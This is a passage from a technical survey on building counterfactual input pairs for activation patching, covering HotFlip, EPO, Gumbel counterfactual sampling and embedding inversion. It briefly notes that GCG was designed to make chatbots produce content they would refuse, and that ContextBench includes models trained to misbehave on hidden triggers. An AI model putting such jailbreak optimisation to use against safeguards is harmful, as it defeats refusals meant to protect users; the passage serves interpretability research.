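A search can change token embeddings gradually, as CLOSS does, but it then has to turn them back into words. Thompson and colleagues note that replacing an optimised embedding with the nearest real one can lose the intended effect. A search can instead keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to rank possible replacements.

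### Ranking every substitution at once

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *HotFlip* to attack classifiers that read text character by character. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding table to get the token's embedding. Since the multiplication also works for values other than 0 and 1, every entry has a gradient, including the zeros. The gradient for "Rome" at the second position estimates how the output would change if that entry increased slightly.

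The estimated effect of replacing token *a* with token *b* at position *i* is the difference between two of these gradients:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i(a \to b) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i,a}} = (E_b - E_a)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

*F* is the score that the search should raise, such as a logit difference. The one-hot entry for token *b* at position *i* is $x_{i,b}$, the embedding of *b* is $E_b$, and $e_i$ is the current embedding at position *i*. The second form shows that a substitution ranks high if the step from the current embedding to the new one is in a direction that raises *F*.

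One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every vocabulary token at every position. For a twelve-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, that covers 600,000 substitutions, each of which would otherwise need its own run of the model.

The estimates are rough because a gradient approximates the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. In the invented example below, the prompt is "The Louvre is in", each landmark is a single token, and *F* is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

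| Replacement for "Louvre" | Gradient | Estimated change in *F* | Actual change in *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "]]" | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| "Vatican" | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| "Colosseum" | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| "Prado" | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Picking the token that the gradient ranks highest would select the brackets, while running the model on the three highest-ranked tokens would find "Colosseum". Gradients are therefore useful for shortlisting tokens but a poor way to make the final choice.

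*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows how badly deliberate manipulation can corrupt the ranking. On an ordinary sentiment classifier, HotFlip flipped 31.7% of the predictions by replacing one token. On a version with manipulated gradients, it typically wasted its first replacement on the first token of the text and needed two replacements to flip a similar share. Few researchers will meet a model altered in this way, but a larger shortlist takes little extra compute and protects against milder errors too.

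HotFlip makes several changes using a beam search that recomputes the gradients after each substitution and stops at a fixed number of edits. Pope and Fern adapted HotFlip to work on tokens and compared it with CLOSS on short film reviews, using a RoBERTa classifier. With the originally suggested settings, HotFlip failed to flip 37.0% of predictions. Widening the beam from 10 texts to 100, and requiring each text's successors to change different positions, reduced the failure rate to 7.1%. However, the edited reviews had a perplexity of 122, against 72.4 for CLOSS, because nothing in HotFlip rewards fluency.

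### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), adds that reward. It extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues created in 2023 to make chatbots produce content they would normally refuse to write. Its objective is the one introduced earlier, *F* − λ *CE*, where *F* may be the activation of a neuron or the margin of a target token. EPO improves eight prompts at once, each in a slot with its own λ. With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used, the procedure is as follows:

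1. Start with eight prompts of twelve random tokens. The eight weights run from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before.
2. For each prompt, compute the one-hot gradients of the whole objective, including the fluency term. Shortlist the 512 highest-ranked tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 children of each prompt. Each child replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
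4. Run the model on all 256 children to measure *F* and the cross-entropy.
5. Fill each slot with the child that scores highest under that slot's λ, whichever prompt it came from. The same child can fill several slots.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until 300 rounds are complete. Every 30 rounds, restart: draw a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep the prompt that scores highest under it and discard the other seven.

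GCG is the special case with one slot and λ = 0. Thompson and colleagues got much worse results when each child could fill only one slot. They added the restarts because both methods often got stuck. A restart discards most of the population, but ten rounds later the prompts were typically better at every level of fluency than they were before the restart.

Each run tested 300 × 256 = 76,800 prompts and took about 200 seconds on one graphics card. One run is not enough, because sixty runs aimed at the same neuron from different random starts reached maximum activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2.

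The settings also need tuning. In related work on attacks, Thompson and colleagues shortlisted 32 tokens instead of 512. Shorter lists made the search converge faster but gave much less fluent prompts.

The table shows the prompts EPO found for the target token "dog" with Pythia-12B. The first three columns are Thompson and colleagues' results. The last column, calculated from the margins and perplexities, gives the weights at which each prompt would score highest among the seven.

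| Prompt | Margin of "dog" | Perplexity | Best for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 | above 10.9 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 1.13 | 94 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 3.24 | 208 | 0.71 to 2.7 |
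| `canine not running and shown by 1. >The` | 3.59 | 341 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 4.57 | 6,718 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 4.62 | 18,840 | below 0.05 |

Perplexity rises with every increase in the margin and nearly triples over the last 0.05 logits. The first three prompts are almost English, while the last two contain fragments of code and hardly any grammar.

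For ordinary text, EPO has little advantage over searching a corpus. Thompson and colleagues also used it to push Pythia's activations in randomly chosen directions, and compared the results with the best matches among 100 million tokens of training text. EPO did better with no limit on cross-entropy, but slightly worse than the corpus with a limit of 6. However, a corpus seldom contains a near-copy of a given sentence, so a researcher who wants an edited version of that sentence still has to search for the edits.

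### Turning EPO into a search for pairs

Because EPO optimises a single text and has no similarity term, nothing in its objective makes it produce a pair.

EPO can still find a minimal pair by accident. The first two prompts in the table are both twelve tokens long and differ only in their last word. Replacing "a" with "your" raises the margin by 2.55 logits and makes "dog" the most likely next token. Such pairs turn up because EPO changes one token at a time, but a researcher can't count on finding one for a prompt they have chosen.

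To search around a chosen prompt, one could start with the original token in every slot and subtract a penalty of α for each changed token. The objective then becomes the combined score *J* for all three goals, with the token-aligned substitution count as the distance and, for example, the margin of the alternative answer as *F*. Thompson and colleagues did not test this adaptation. The shortlist at each position should always include the original token, so that the search can undo an edit. The distance term needs no gradient, because a substitution changes the count by +1, −1 or 0, and the program can work out which in advance.

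The search could also replace the penalty with an edit budget, rejecting any child that differs from the original in more than, say, three positions. Either way, the two inputs stay aligned for patching because EPO only substitutes tokens.

When only one token can be changed, evolutionary search is unnecessary. Testing all 512 shortlisted tokens at each of twelve positions takes 6,144 runs of the model, about 8% of the number in a full EPO run. It makes sense to try this first, since no edit can be smaller than one token.

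Searches that edit classifier inputs already penalize and cap the number of changed tokens. CLOSS ranks candidate edits by the target label's score minus the share of tokens changed. In Pope and Fern's main experiments, it also never changes more than 15% of the tokens.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replace each token of an original text with a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Probabilities can change gradually, so gradient descent can adjust them directly. The objective combines the classifier's margin, the text's log-probability under a language model and its similarity to the original. Finally, the program draws texts from the distributions until the classifier mislabels one. On news articles, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

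The similarity term would need replacing before this method could generate counterfactuals. It compares embeddings, which favours edits that preserve the meaning, and so leads towards adversarial examples. A better term for this purpose would be the expected number of changed tokens,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \pi_i(x_i)\right)$$

where $\pi_i(x_i)$ is the probability of keeping the original token at position *i*. This is also an untested adaptation, but the sum is differentiable, so it would fit into the same objective.

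All these searches hold one member of the pair fixed. No published method seems to optimise both members for a single model. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) optimises two texts together, but they are a prompt and its output, such as a French prompt that GPT-2 continues in English. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) comes closer, with a program that makes two edited versions of a natural sentence. One version becomes less probable under the first of two models but not under the second, and the other does the reverse. The search therefore produces both sentences, but the pair is built to expose a disagreement between two models, not a change in one model's behaviour.

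Searching for the original and the counterfactual jointly would allow more freedom. The search could choose a sentence in which a single word matters a great deal, much as a person might write "will now leave" so that "not" can later replace "now". Fixing the original avoids the risk of finding sentences that are unusually sensitive to one word and reveal little about the inputs the researcher cares about.

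### Why single-token steps get stuck

EPO, like the one-word-at-a-time searches that CLOSS was designed to improve on, has trouble with changes that work only together. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a word made of two tokens. Replacing either token alone produces a non-word, which makes the text much less fluent and may not help the output. Replacing both could improve fluency and the output together, but the search has to pass through a non-word first.

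Suppose a tokenizer splits "Kremlin" into "Krem" and "lin", and "Colosseum" into "Colos" and "seum". The search starts from "The Kremlin is in" and tries to raise the logit of "Rome" relative to that of "Moscow". The numbers are invented, and the last column subtracts 1 for each changed token.

| Landmark | Logit difference | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.1, α = 1 |
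|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremlin | −4.0 | 4.0 | −8.0 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Coloslin | −3.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 | −4.2 | −5.2 |
| Kremseum | −3.8 | 7.2 | −11.0 | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| Colosseum | 3.0 | 4.2 | −1.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

With λ at 1, "Colosseum" is by far the best choice, but replacing either token first lowers the score. The starting text is a local optimum, meaning no single substitution improves on it. The gradient doesn't help because it estimates the effect of replacing each token with the other still in place.

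With λ at 0.1, "Coloslin" scores slightly better than the original, so the slot with the lowest weight can keep it. One of its children may then complete the word as "Colosseum", which scores better than the starting text at every weight from 0.1 to 10. Because all the slots choose from the same pool, "Colosseum" can also fill the slots with higher weights. This is one reason a population with different weights gets stuck less often than a search with a single weight.

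A distance penalty closes this route. In the last column, "Coloslin" again scores worse than the original because the penalty applies to an edit that hasn't yet achieved anything. An edit budget of two tokens would leave the route open. For a pair search, it therefore seems better to limit the number of edits during the search and then undo unnecessary ones at the end, as in the headline example. The penalty could also be raised gradually. *ADAPT* (2026), a method for finding text that activates a chosen feature, applies the higher values of its fluency penalty only in later rounds.

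Thompson and colleagues suggest two other remedies: letting the search insert and delete tokens, and averaging the gradient over several neighbouring texts. Insertions and deletions would be better suited to explanations than to patching, because they break the alignment between the two inputs that patching relies on.

### Larger steps with a second model

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tackle the problem by letting a second model change many tokens at once. They developed two variants of EPO:

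- EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for more natural versions, along with some new ideas. EPO then continues from the results.
- EPO-Inpainting stops every 15 rounds and freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the target most. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, rewrites the rest.

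Both take far larger steps than plain EPO. In a 36-token prompt, EPO-Inpainting freezes nine tokens chosen for their activation and about seven more at random, and LLaDA rewrites the remaining 20 or so. This can replace a whole phrase, but it would also remove most of the resemblance to an original input. A search for pairs would have to freeze everything except the edited words and perhaps their immediate neighbours.

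To compare the methods, Graham and colleagues built *ContextBench*, a benchmark of 715 tasks presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In 205 tasks, a method must write text that strongly activates a specific feature of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into components that ideally each correspond to one concept. In another 500, it must edit one sentence of a short story so that a different word becomes the likely ending. The remaining tasks concern ten models trained to misbehave in response to hidden triggers, which the methods seldom recovered.

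For each task, the benchmark uses a method's strongest result with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit is meant to exclude repetition and the upper one gibberish. This is a very generous range, equivalent to perplexities from 20 to about 8,100. The sixth prompt in the "dog" table, with its stray brackets and equals sign, has a cross-entropy of 8.8 under Pythia, so it would qualify here but not under Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6. Its cross-entropy might differ under other models.

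Graham and colleagues also checked cross-entropy against human judgement. Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts from 0 to 5, and their average ratings put the texts in nearly the same order as cross-entropy did (rank correlation 0.94). This supports using cross-entropy to tell natural sentences from broken ones. However, the ratings covered the full scale, and a high correlation over such a wide range doesn't establish that cross-entropy can separate two fairly natural edits.

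The next table gives results for the feature task on 102 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Activations are scaled so that 1 is the strongest activation the researchers found in a corpus of ordinary text. A method's win rate is the share of features on which its best text beat plain EPO's best text.

| Source of the text | Beats EPO | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 57% | 3.56 |
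| EPO-Inpainting | 60% | 3.79 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3% | 0.45 |
| Corpus examples | 4% | 0.85 |

The two variants improve only modestly on EPO. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist's win rate runs from 47% to 66%, so its advantage could be due to chance. The interval for EPO-Inpainting starts just above 50%. The gradient methods outperform GPT-4o alone by a much larger margin, even though GPT-4o was given a description of each feature and its strongest corpus examples.

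On the story task, the order is reversed. There is no result for EPO-Inpainting because a difference between two logits can't be divided among the tokens as the method requires.

| Source of the edit | Beats EPO | Average gain in logit difference | Texts within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 1.80 | 374 |
| EPO-Assist | 69% | 1.65 | 1,597 |
| GPT-4o alone | 88% | 2.41 | 2,639 |
| People | 23% | 1.78 | 67 |

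The win rates exaggerate the differences, because they compare each method's best text and some methods had many more attempts within the limits. EPO-Assist usually beats EPO even though its average gain is slightly smaller. Human edits worked about as well on average as EPO's, but there were only 67 of them. GPT-4o's lead is more convincing because it also has the highest average. However, GPT-4o was given the target word, an advantage that EPO-Assist's helper did not have.

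For a pair with two known answers, a gradient search may not be worth the effort. Asking a capable language model for edits and testing each one on the studied model is simpler, and it gave stronger results here even with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Gradients are most useful when the target is inside the network, because a language model then has little information about which edits would work.

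### When the search finds the wrong meaning

The story task resembles a search for counterfactual pairs because it starts from an original sentence and has two named answers. In one story, Max tries a new mountain trail. To make "injured" a likelier ending than "triumphant", EPO changed "He checked the weather forecast and packed extra water" to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear". The edit is sensible but changes five of the nine words, and "unsuitable" alone may have been enough. The search had no distance term to penalize the extra changes.

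Another story ends with economic experts judging a politician's healthcare plan. The original ending is "sound" and the target is "rash", meaning "hasty". EPO replaced a sentence about the politician's research with "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". Shingles causes a rash, so the new sentence makes "rash" more likely by evoking the word's medical sense, without giving any reason to think the plan is hasty.

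The objective allows this because a token has only one logit, regardless of the sense in which it is used. The two texts are useless as a pair for studying how the model judges policies, because patching between them would probably identify components that respond to medical vocabulary.

A simple check is to measure whether the edit also raises the probability of other words with the intended meaning. An edit that raises "hasty" and "reckless" along with "rash" has probably changed the story, while one that raises only "rash" has probably changed the sense of the word. Each story in the benchmark comes with five suitable target words, so a search could require an edit to raise all of them. Graham and colleagues use only the first in their main evaluation.

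In a random sample of 20 stories, EPO took a shortcut in ten. It inserted the target word into the sentence in eight, switched to another sense of the target word in one, and reversed a sentence's implication with a conjunction in another. EPO-Assist inserted the target word in two stories and used neither of the other shortcuts. Banning the target word, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog", prevents the most common shortcut.

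Whether a shortcut is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to know. Graham and colleagues point out that if a feature responds to the spelling of a word instead of a concept, a search that exploits this reveals something about the feature. In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrote unsuccessful prompts based on a misleading published description of a feature. Gradient searches showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1". Thompson and colleagues found that a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example" also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which few people would have thought to test. Even the shingles sentence would help someone who wanted to know what makes the model write "rash", because it shows that medical words can do so in a story about policy.

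The conjunctions are a less clear case. One story contains the sentence "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system", and EPO changed the likely ending from "secure" to "vulnerable" by adding "however" at the end. Graham and colleagues class this as gaming the objective, since nothing about the locks has changed. As a counterfactual, though, it is one of the best edits in the benchmark, because it adds one word to an otherwise unchanged sentence and identifies a cue that the prediction depends on.

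## Sampling fluent pairs from the model's own distribution

Every search described so far has to keep its edited text natural, either by penalising cross-entropy or by filling gaps with plausible words. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by having language models generate both texts. They sample a sentence from a model, alter the model, and work out what the altered model would have generated with the same sampling randomness.

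### Sampling as logits plus noise

To generate text, a program picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. One way to do this is the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to each logit and takes the token with the highest total:

$$y = \arg\max_{v}\,(z_v + g_v)$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token *v* and $g_v$ is its noise. Each noise value is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below *x* is exp(−e^(−*x*)). With this distribution, the sampler selects each token with exactly its probability under the model.

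Because the noise doesn't depend on the model, the program can save it and add it to the logits of an altered model. Suppose there are only two tokens, and their noise values are 0.1 and 0.8:

| Model | Logits | Logits plus noise | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.1, 1.8 | first |
| Strongly altered | 1.0, 1.5 | 1.1, 2.3 | second |
| Slightly altered | 1.9, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.8 | first |

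The noise adds 0.7 more to the second token's logit than to the first's, so the first token is chosen only if its original logit is more than 0.7 higher. It is 1.0 higher in the original model and 0.9 higher in the slightly altered one, but 0.5 lower in the strongly altered one.

Sharing the noise removes differences due to chance. The original model picks the first token 73% of the time and the slightly altered model 71%. If each sampled independently, their choices would differ in 40% of cases. With shared noise, they differ in only 2% of cases, those where the noise favours the second token by between 0.9 and 1.0.

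For a whole string, the program saves a noise value for every vocabulary token at every position and reuses these values when the altered model generates text. Even if the two models differ on only 2% of tokens, about 40% of 25-token strings will contain at least one difference, and after the first one the models are continuing different texts.

### Inferring the noise behind an existing string

Usually nobody has saved the noise, but Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw noise values that would have produced the string. For each token in it, the steps are as follows, with numbers for the case in which the original model chose the first of the two tokens:

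1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, here ln(e² + e¹) = 2.31. Suppose the draw is 2.1.
2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning total. Suppose the second token gets 1.8.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total. The noise is (2.1 − 2.0, 1.8 − 1.0) = (0.1, 0.8).

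Another draw might give totals of 3.0 and 0.5, which means noise of (1.0, −0.5). With that noise, even the strongly altered model keeps the first token, by 2.0 to 1.0. One string can therefore have many counterfactuals. Across all the noise that fits the observed choice, the strongly altered model picks the first token 52% of the time, compared with 38% when it samples with fresh noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always makes the observed token more likely. The two strings therefore tend to be similar, although the method doesn't measure edit distance.

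The result assumes that the model samples with the Gumbel-max trick. Other procedures give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. For example, inverse transform sampling lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains a random number. If "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a random number of 0.69 gives "Rome". If an alteration changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.62 and 0.33, the same number gives "London", although "Rome" gained more probability than "London".

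The Gumbel-max trick rules out such switches, a property known as counterfactual stability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model samples token A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, the model is certain to sample A again. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other stable procedures exist, so the counterfactual string is one reasonable reconstruction of what the altered model would have written. It is the only answer when the original program used the trick and saved its noise.

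### What shared noise does and doesn't provide

If the original string is a sample from the original model, its counterfactual is a sample from the altered one. So neither needs a fluency penalty, but how much sense they make depends on the models. One GPT-2 XL sample, for example, mentions two television baking contests and adds that "it's more than a million years old".

The pair reflects a change to the model. The method doesn't aim for a large output change or a small edit, so the counterfactual may be identical to the original or share only the prompt with it.

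Chatzi and colleagues keep the model fixed and change the prompt instead, for example by renaming the heroine of a story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. The two prompts form a counterfactual input pair, and the shared noise makes their continuations comparable. Sharing noise could also help the chatbot searches described earlier, where some apparent contrasts may come from random sampling. With it, an edit that left the model's probabilities unchanged would produce the same response.

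### Narrow interventions that changed unrelated text

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to test whether supposedly narrow changes to a model have only narrow effects. For each intervention, they gave the original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, had it write up to 25 more tokens for each, and generated a counterfactual for each result from the altered model. Since few of the sentences were related to the intervention, a precise intervention should have left most of them unchanged.

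Two of the interventions used MEMIT, which edits a model's weights to change a stored fact. Others steered the model by shifting its activations as it ran. The last column counts unchanged sentences among the five randomly chosen pairs that the paper prints for each model.

| Intervention | Model | Intended effect | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | the Louvre is in Rome | 4 of 5 |
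| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | koalas live in New Zealand | 4 of 5 |
| Steering | GPT-2 XL | male biographies become female | 0 of 5 |
| Steering | Llama 3 8B | male biographies become female | 0 of 5 |
| Steering | Llama 3 8B | answers become more truthful | 0 of 5 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 8B | the model follows instructions | 0 of 5 |

MEMIT was the most precise, with a normalised edit distance of 10–15% for both facts. Instruction tuning retrains the whole model, so its broad effect is unsurprising. The steering results are more worrying, because steering the gender in biographies also altered sentences about a trade union and the Belfast Agreement. Even the koala edit changed a moth's location from south-eastern Mexico to south-eastern Switzerland, perhaps because that sentence also describes where an animal lives.

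These distances exaggerate how much the models changed, since one different token can redirect the rest of a sentence. A researcher could measure the change directly by running both models on the same text and computing the KL divergence at each position.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the Louvre edit on 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The 45.4% figure overstates the edit's failures because three of the thirteen prompts that produced these sentences already contained the word "Paris".

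Where the city did change, other details often changed with it. In one original, Bernard le Gendre founds the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and in the counterfactual Pope Hadrian founds it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues mention that the edit may have damaged other knowledge, or that the model may simply associate Rome with popes. To separate these explanations, one could replace "Paris" with "Rome" by hand and let the *unedited* model continue with the same noise. If the pope still appears, the association is enough to explain why he appears in the counterfactual.

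### Starting from text that a person wrote

The inference steps work on any string, but the inferred noise is less useful if the model would almost never write that string. Suppose a student's misspelling has a logit 8 below that of the model's most likely token. The inferred noise must boost the misspelling by more than 8 logits relative to that token. The same boost applies at that position in the counterfactual, even if the preceding words have changed and the misspelling no longer fits.

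McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, met this problem when rewriting students' work to earn a different score. They infer the noise with a prompt that gives the original score, then change the score in the prompt and reuse the noise, multiplied by a factor β:

$$y = \arg\max_{v}\,(z'_v + \beta g_v)$$

In the main experiments, β is 0.1 for short summaries and 0.05 for essays. At 0.1, a push of 8 logits shrinks to 0.8, which matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. The output is then no longer an ordinary sample from the model. Fluency collapsed outside the reported range of values, which goes up to 1.

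The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Similarity is the closeness score from earlier, counted in characters. Validity measures how well the requested score agrees with an automatic grader's score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Method | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
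| Prompt and noise | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Trained model | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Trained model and noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Training first teaches the model to write like students, then to distinguish work with different scores. After the first stage alone, reusing the noise raised similarity on the summaries to 0.795 but left validity at about zero, so the model was largely copying. After both stages, reusing the noise made the summaries more similar with little loss of validity, but on essays it reduced validity by a third.

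### Turning an altered representation back into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, start from an altered embedding. Their aim is to find out in words what such an alteration changes. For a text *s*, an encoder enc and an alteration *f*, the counterfactual is

$$s' = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big)$$

The encoder, GTR-base, turns a short biography into one embedding. The main experiments shift the embeddings of men's biographies so that their mean and covariance match those of women's biographies, or the reverse. A second model then drafts a text from the new embedding, and a third repeatedly compares the draft's embedding with the new one and corrects the draft.

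The alteration usually had the intended effect. Raters thought 3% of the original women's biographies were about men, compared with 82% of the counterfactuals. For men's biographies, the share they thought were about women rose from 10% to 86%.

The texts also showed associations beyond names and pronouns. Biographies of doctors often lost the title "Dr." and gained "Ms." when the subject became a woman. In one pair, the American Board of Pediatrics certifies a man, while the American Academy of Nurse Practitioners certifies his female counterpart. When the subject became a man, "developer" and "managers" became more common. Avitan and colleagues compared the counterfactuals with texts they had encoded and decoded without alteration, which removes much of the decoder's own influence. Some remains, since the lists of most-changed words also contain fragments such as "kau" and "0560".

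Under Mistral 7B, the original texts had an average perplexity of 22.6, the decoder's unaltered reconstructions 18.2 and the gender-swapped texts 18.3. The lower perplexity probably reflects blander wording, and the decoder can change numbers and places or paraphrase a sentence even when it reconstructs unaltered text. Raters preferred the original's grammar more often than the counterfactual's for all six combinations of alteration and direction, by 37 to 6 in one case. The paper reports no significant decline in grammar, but its test counts every tie as a vote against the original.

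### Using the strings as input pairs

Both methods produce two strings, but neither checks how one fixed model responds to them. To use them as a counterfactual input pair, a researcher has to run the studied model on both and measure all three goals again.

Strings sampled with shared noise may need shortening before use. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, the original text about the Louvre includes "in the city of Paris and contains four major museums, the largest one". The counterfactual replaces "Paris" with "Rome", otherwise matches the original through "museums, the", and then continues with "British". Cutting both texts after "museums, the" leaves two prompts that differ in one word and align token for token, if each city name is a single token.

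The output change on these prompts is unknown, because "British" came from the *edited* model. A researcher studying the original GPT-2 XL would compare its logits for "largest" and "British" on both prompts. The change may be small, since in the two-token example the choice switches when the first token's lead falls from 1.0 to just below 0.7 logits.

Fluency also needs measuring again, because "Rome" is a likely continuation for the edited model but probably not for the original. If its probability is 0.5 under the edited model and 0.005 under the original, that word alone makes the text's total log-probability 4.6 lower under the original.

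Decoded biographies need more work because they often differ in length and in many words. The unaltered reconstruction is a better comparison than the original biography because it has also passed through the decoder. The researcher can restore differing words one at a time, as in the headline example, while checking that the studied model's output still changes. For a known contrast such as Paris and Rome, a template is much quicker. These methods are more useful when a researcher has an altered model or embedding and doesn't yet know which words it affects.

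## How similarity between the inputs limits what patching can find

A small difference between the two inputs makes a patching result easier to interpret, but patching detects only components that respond to that difference, because copying an activation that is the same in both runs changes nothing.

### What the Merkel and Biden pair leaves out

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which a model completes with "Germany" and "America". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It doesn't find components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because those work the same way on both prompts. These components still matter, because without them the model might output a political party instead.

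As with the Colosseum prompts, finding those components requires a different pair. For example, pairing the original sentence with "Angela Merkel is a speaker of", which the model should complete with "German", changes the kind of answer but keeps the person the same.

Researchers can also switch a component off by replacing its activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. This needs no second prompt and can reveal components that the Merkel and Biden pair misses. But it doesn't show which information a component carries, and it tends to push the model further from its normal operation than a patch from an ordinary sentence does. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer pairs for both reasons.

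### Five corruptions of one sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda also list several ways to corrupt the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object. The table gives one example of each, with the three names in the order they appear.

| Corruption | Names | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
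| None (clean prompt) | John, Mary, John | Mary | – |
| Replace a name and keep the pattern | John, Alice, John | Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| Change who gives the milk | John, Mary, Mary | John | The name and the position of the indirect object |
| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | John | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| Break the pattern | John, Mary, Alice | unclear | What is specific to this task, such as detecting that a name appears twice |
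| Replace all the names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | unclear | All the relevant components |

Two of these corruptions change the answer from "Mary" to "John". Changing who gives the milk also moves the answer from the second name to the first, while exchanging the names throughout keeps it second. If an attention head carries only the information "the answer is the second name", patching it can affect the output when the giver changes, but not when the names are exchanged. Patching a head that carries the name itself can affect the output in both cases, so comparing the two results shows which kind of head it is.

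The example also shows that changing the fewest words doesn't always change the fewest properties. Changing the giver replaces one word but alters both the name and the position of the indirect object, while exchanging the names replaces three words but alters only the name. A search that minimises edit distance would choose the one-word edit, even if the researcher wanted to study names separately from positions.

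The location of an edit also affects what patching can find. In GPT-style models, each token position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so all activations before the first changed token are identical in both runs. When only the giver changes, the whole first sentence is the same, so patching can't reveal anything about how the model processed the two names when they first appeared.

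### When to use narrow and wide differences

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences for exploration, when the researcher doesn't yet know which components matter. If the corrupted prompt replaces all three names, restoring one component often achieves little, because the other components still carry the wrong names. Damaging components one at a time can make many of them seem important, because an activation from a very different prompt can be wrong in many ways at once. A narrow difference makes restoring more sensitive and damaging less so, and it gives the researcher a better idea of what information each component carries.

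To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher replaces the activations of every component *outside* the circuit with corrupted ones and checks that the model behaves as before.

A narrow pair would make this test too easy. Suppose a proposed circuit contains only the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. If all the other activations come from the Biden sentence, they still carry the information that the answer should be a country, and the circuit passes. If they come from "The recipe calls for two cups of", that information is missing and the circuit probably fails, as it should, because it is incomplete.

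### AND and OR gates

Patching with a narrow pair can also miss a component that handles a cue the model uses. In the earlier example, component C produces the answer and needs either both A and B (an AND gate) or just one of them (an OR gate). Suppose A and B each detect a different cue in the text.

The first row of the table restates Heimersheim and Nanda's result, which assumes that both cues change between the prompts. The other rows apply the same reasoning to pairs in which only one cue changes. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring the corrupted run "denoising" and damaging the clean run "noising".

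| Cues in the clean prompt | Cues in the corrupted prompt | AND: restoring finds | AND: damaging finds | OR: restoring finds | OR: damaging finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's and B's | neither | C | A, B, C | A, B, C | C |
| A's and B's | B's only | A, C | A, C | answer unchanged | answer unchanged |
| A's only | neither | answer unchanged | answer unchanged | A, C | A, C |

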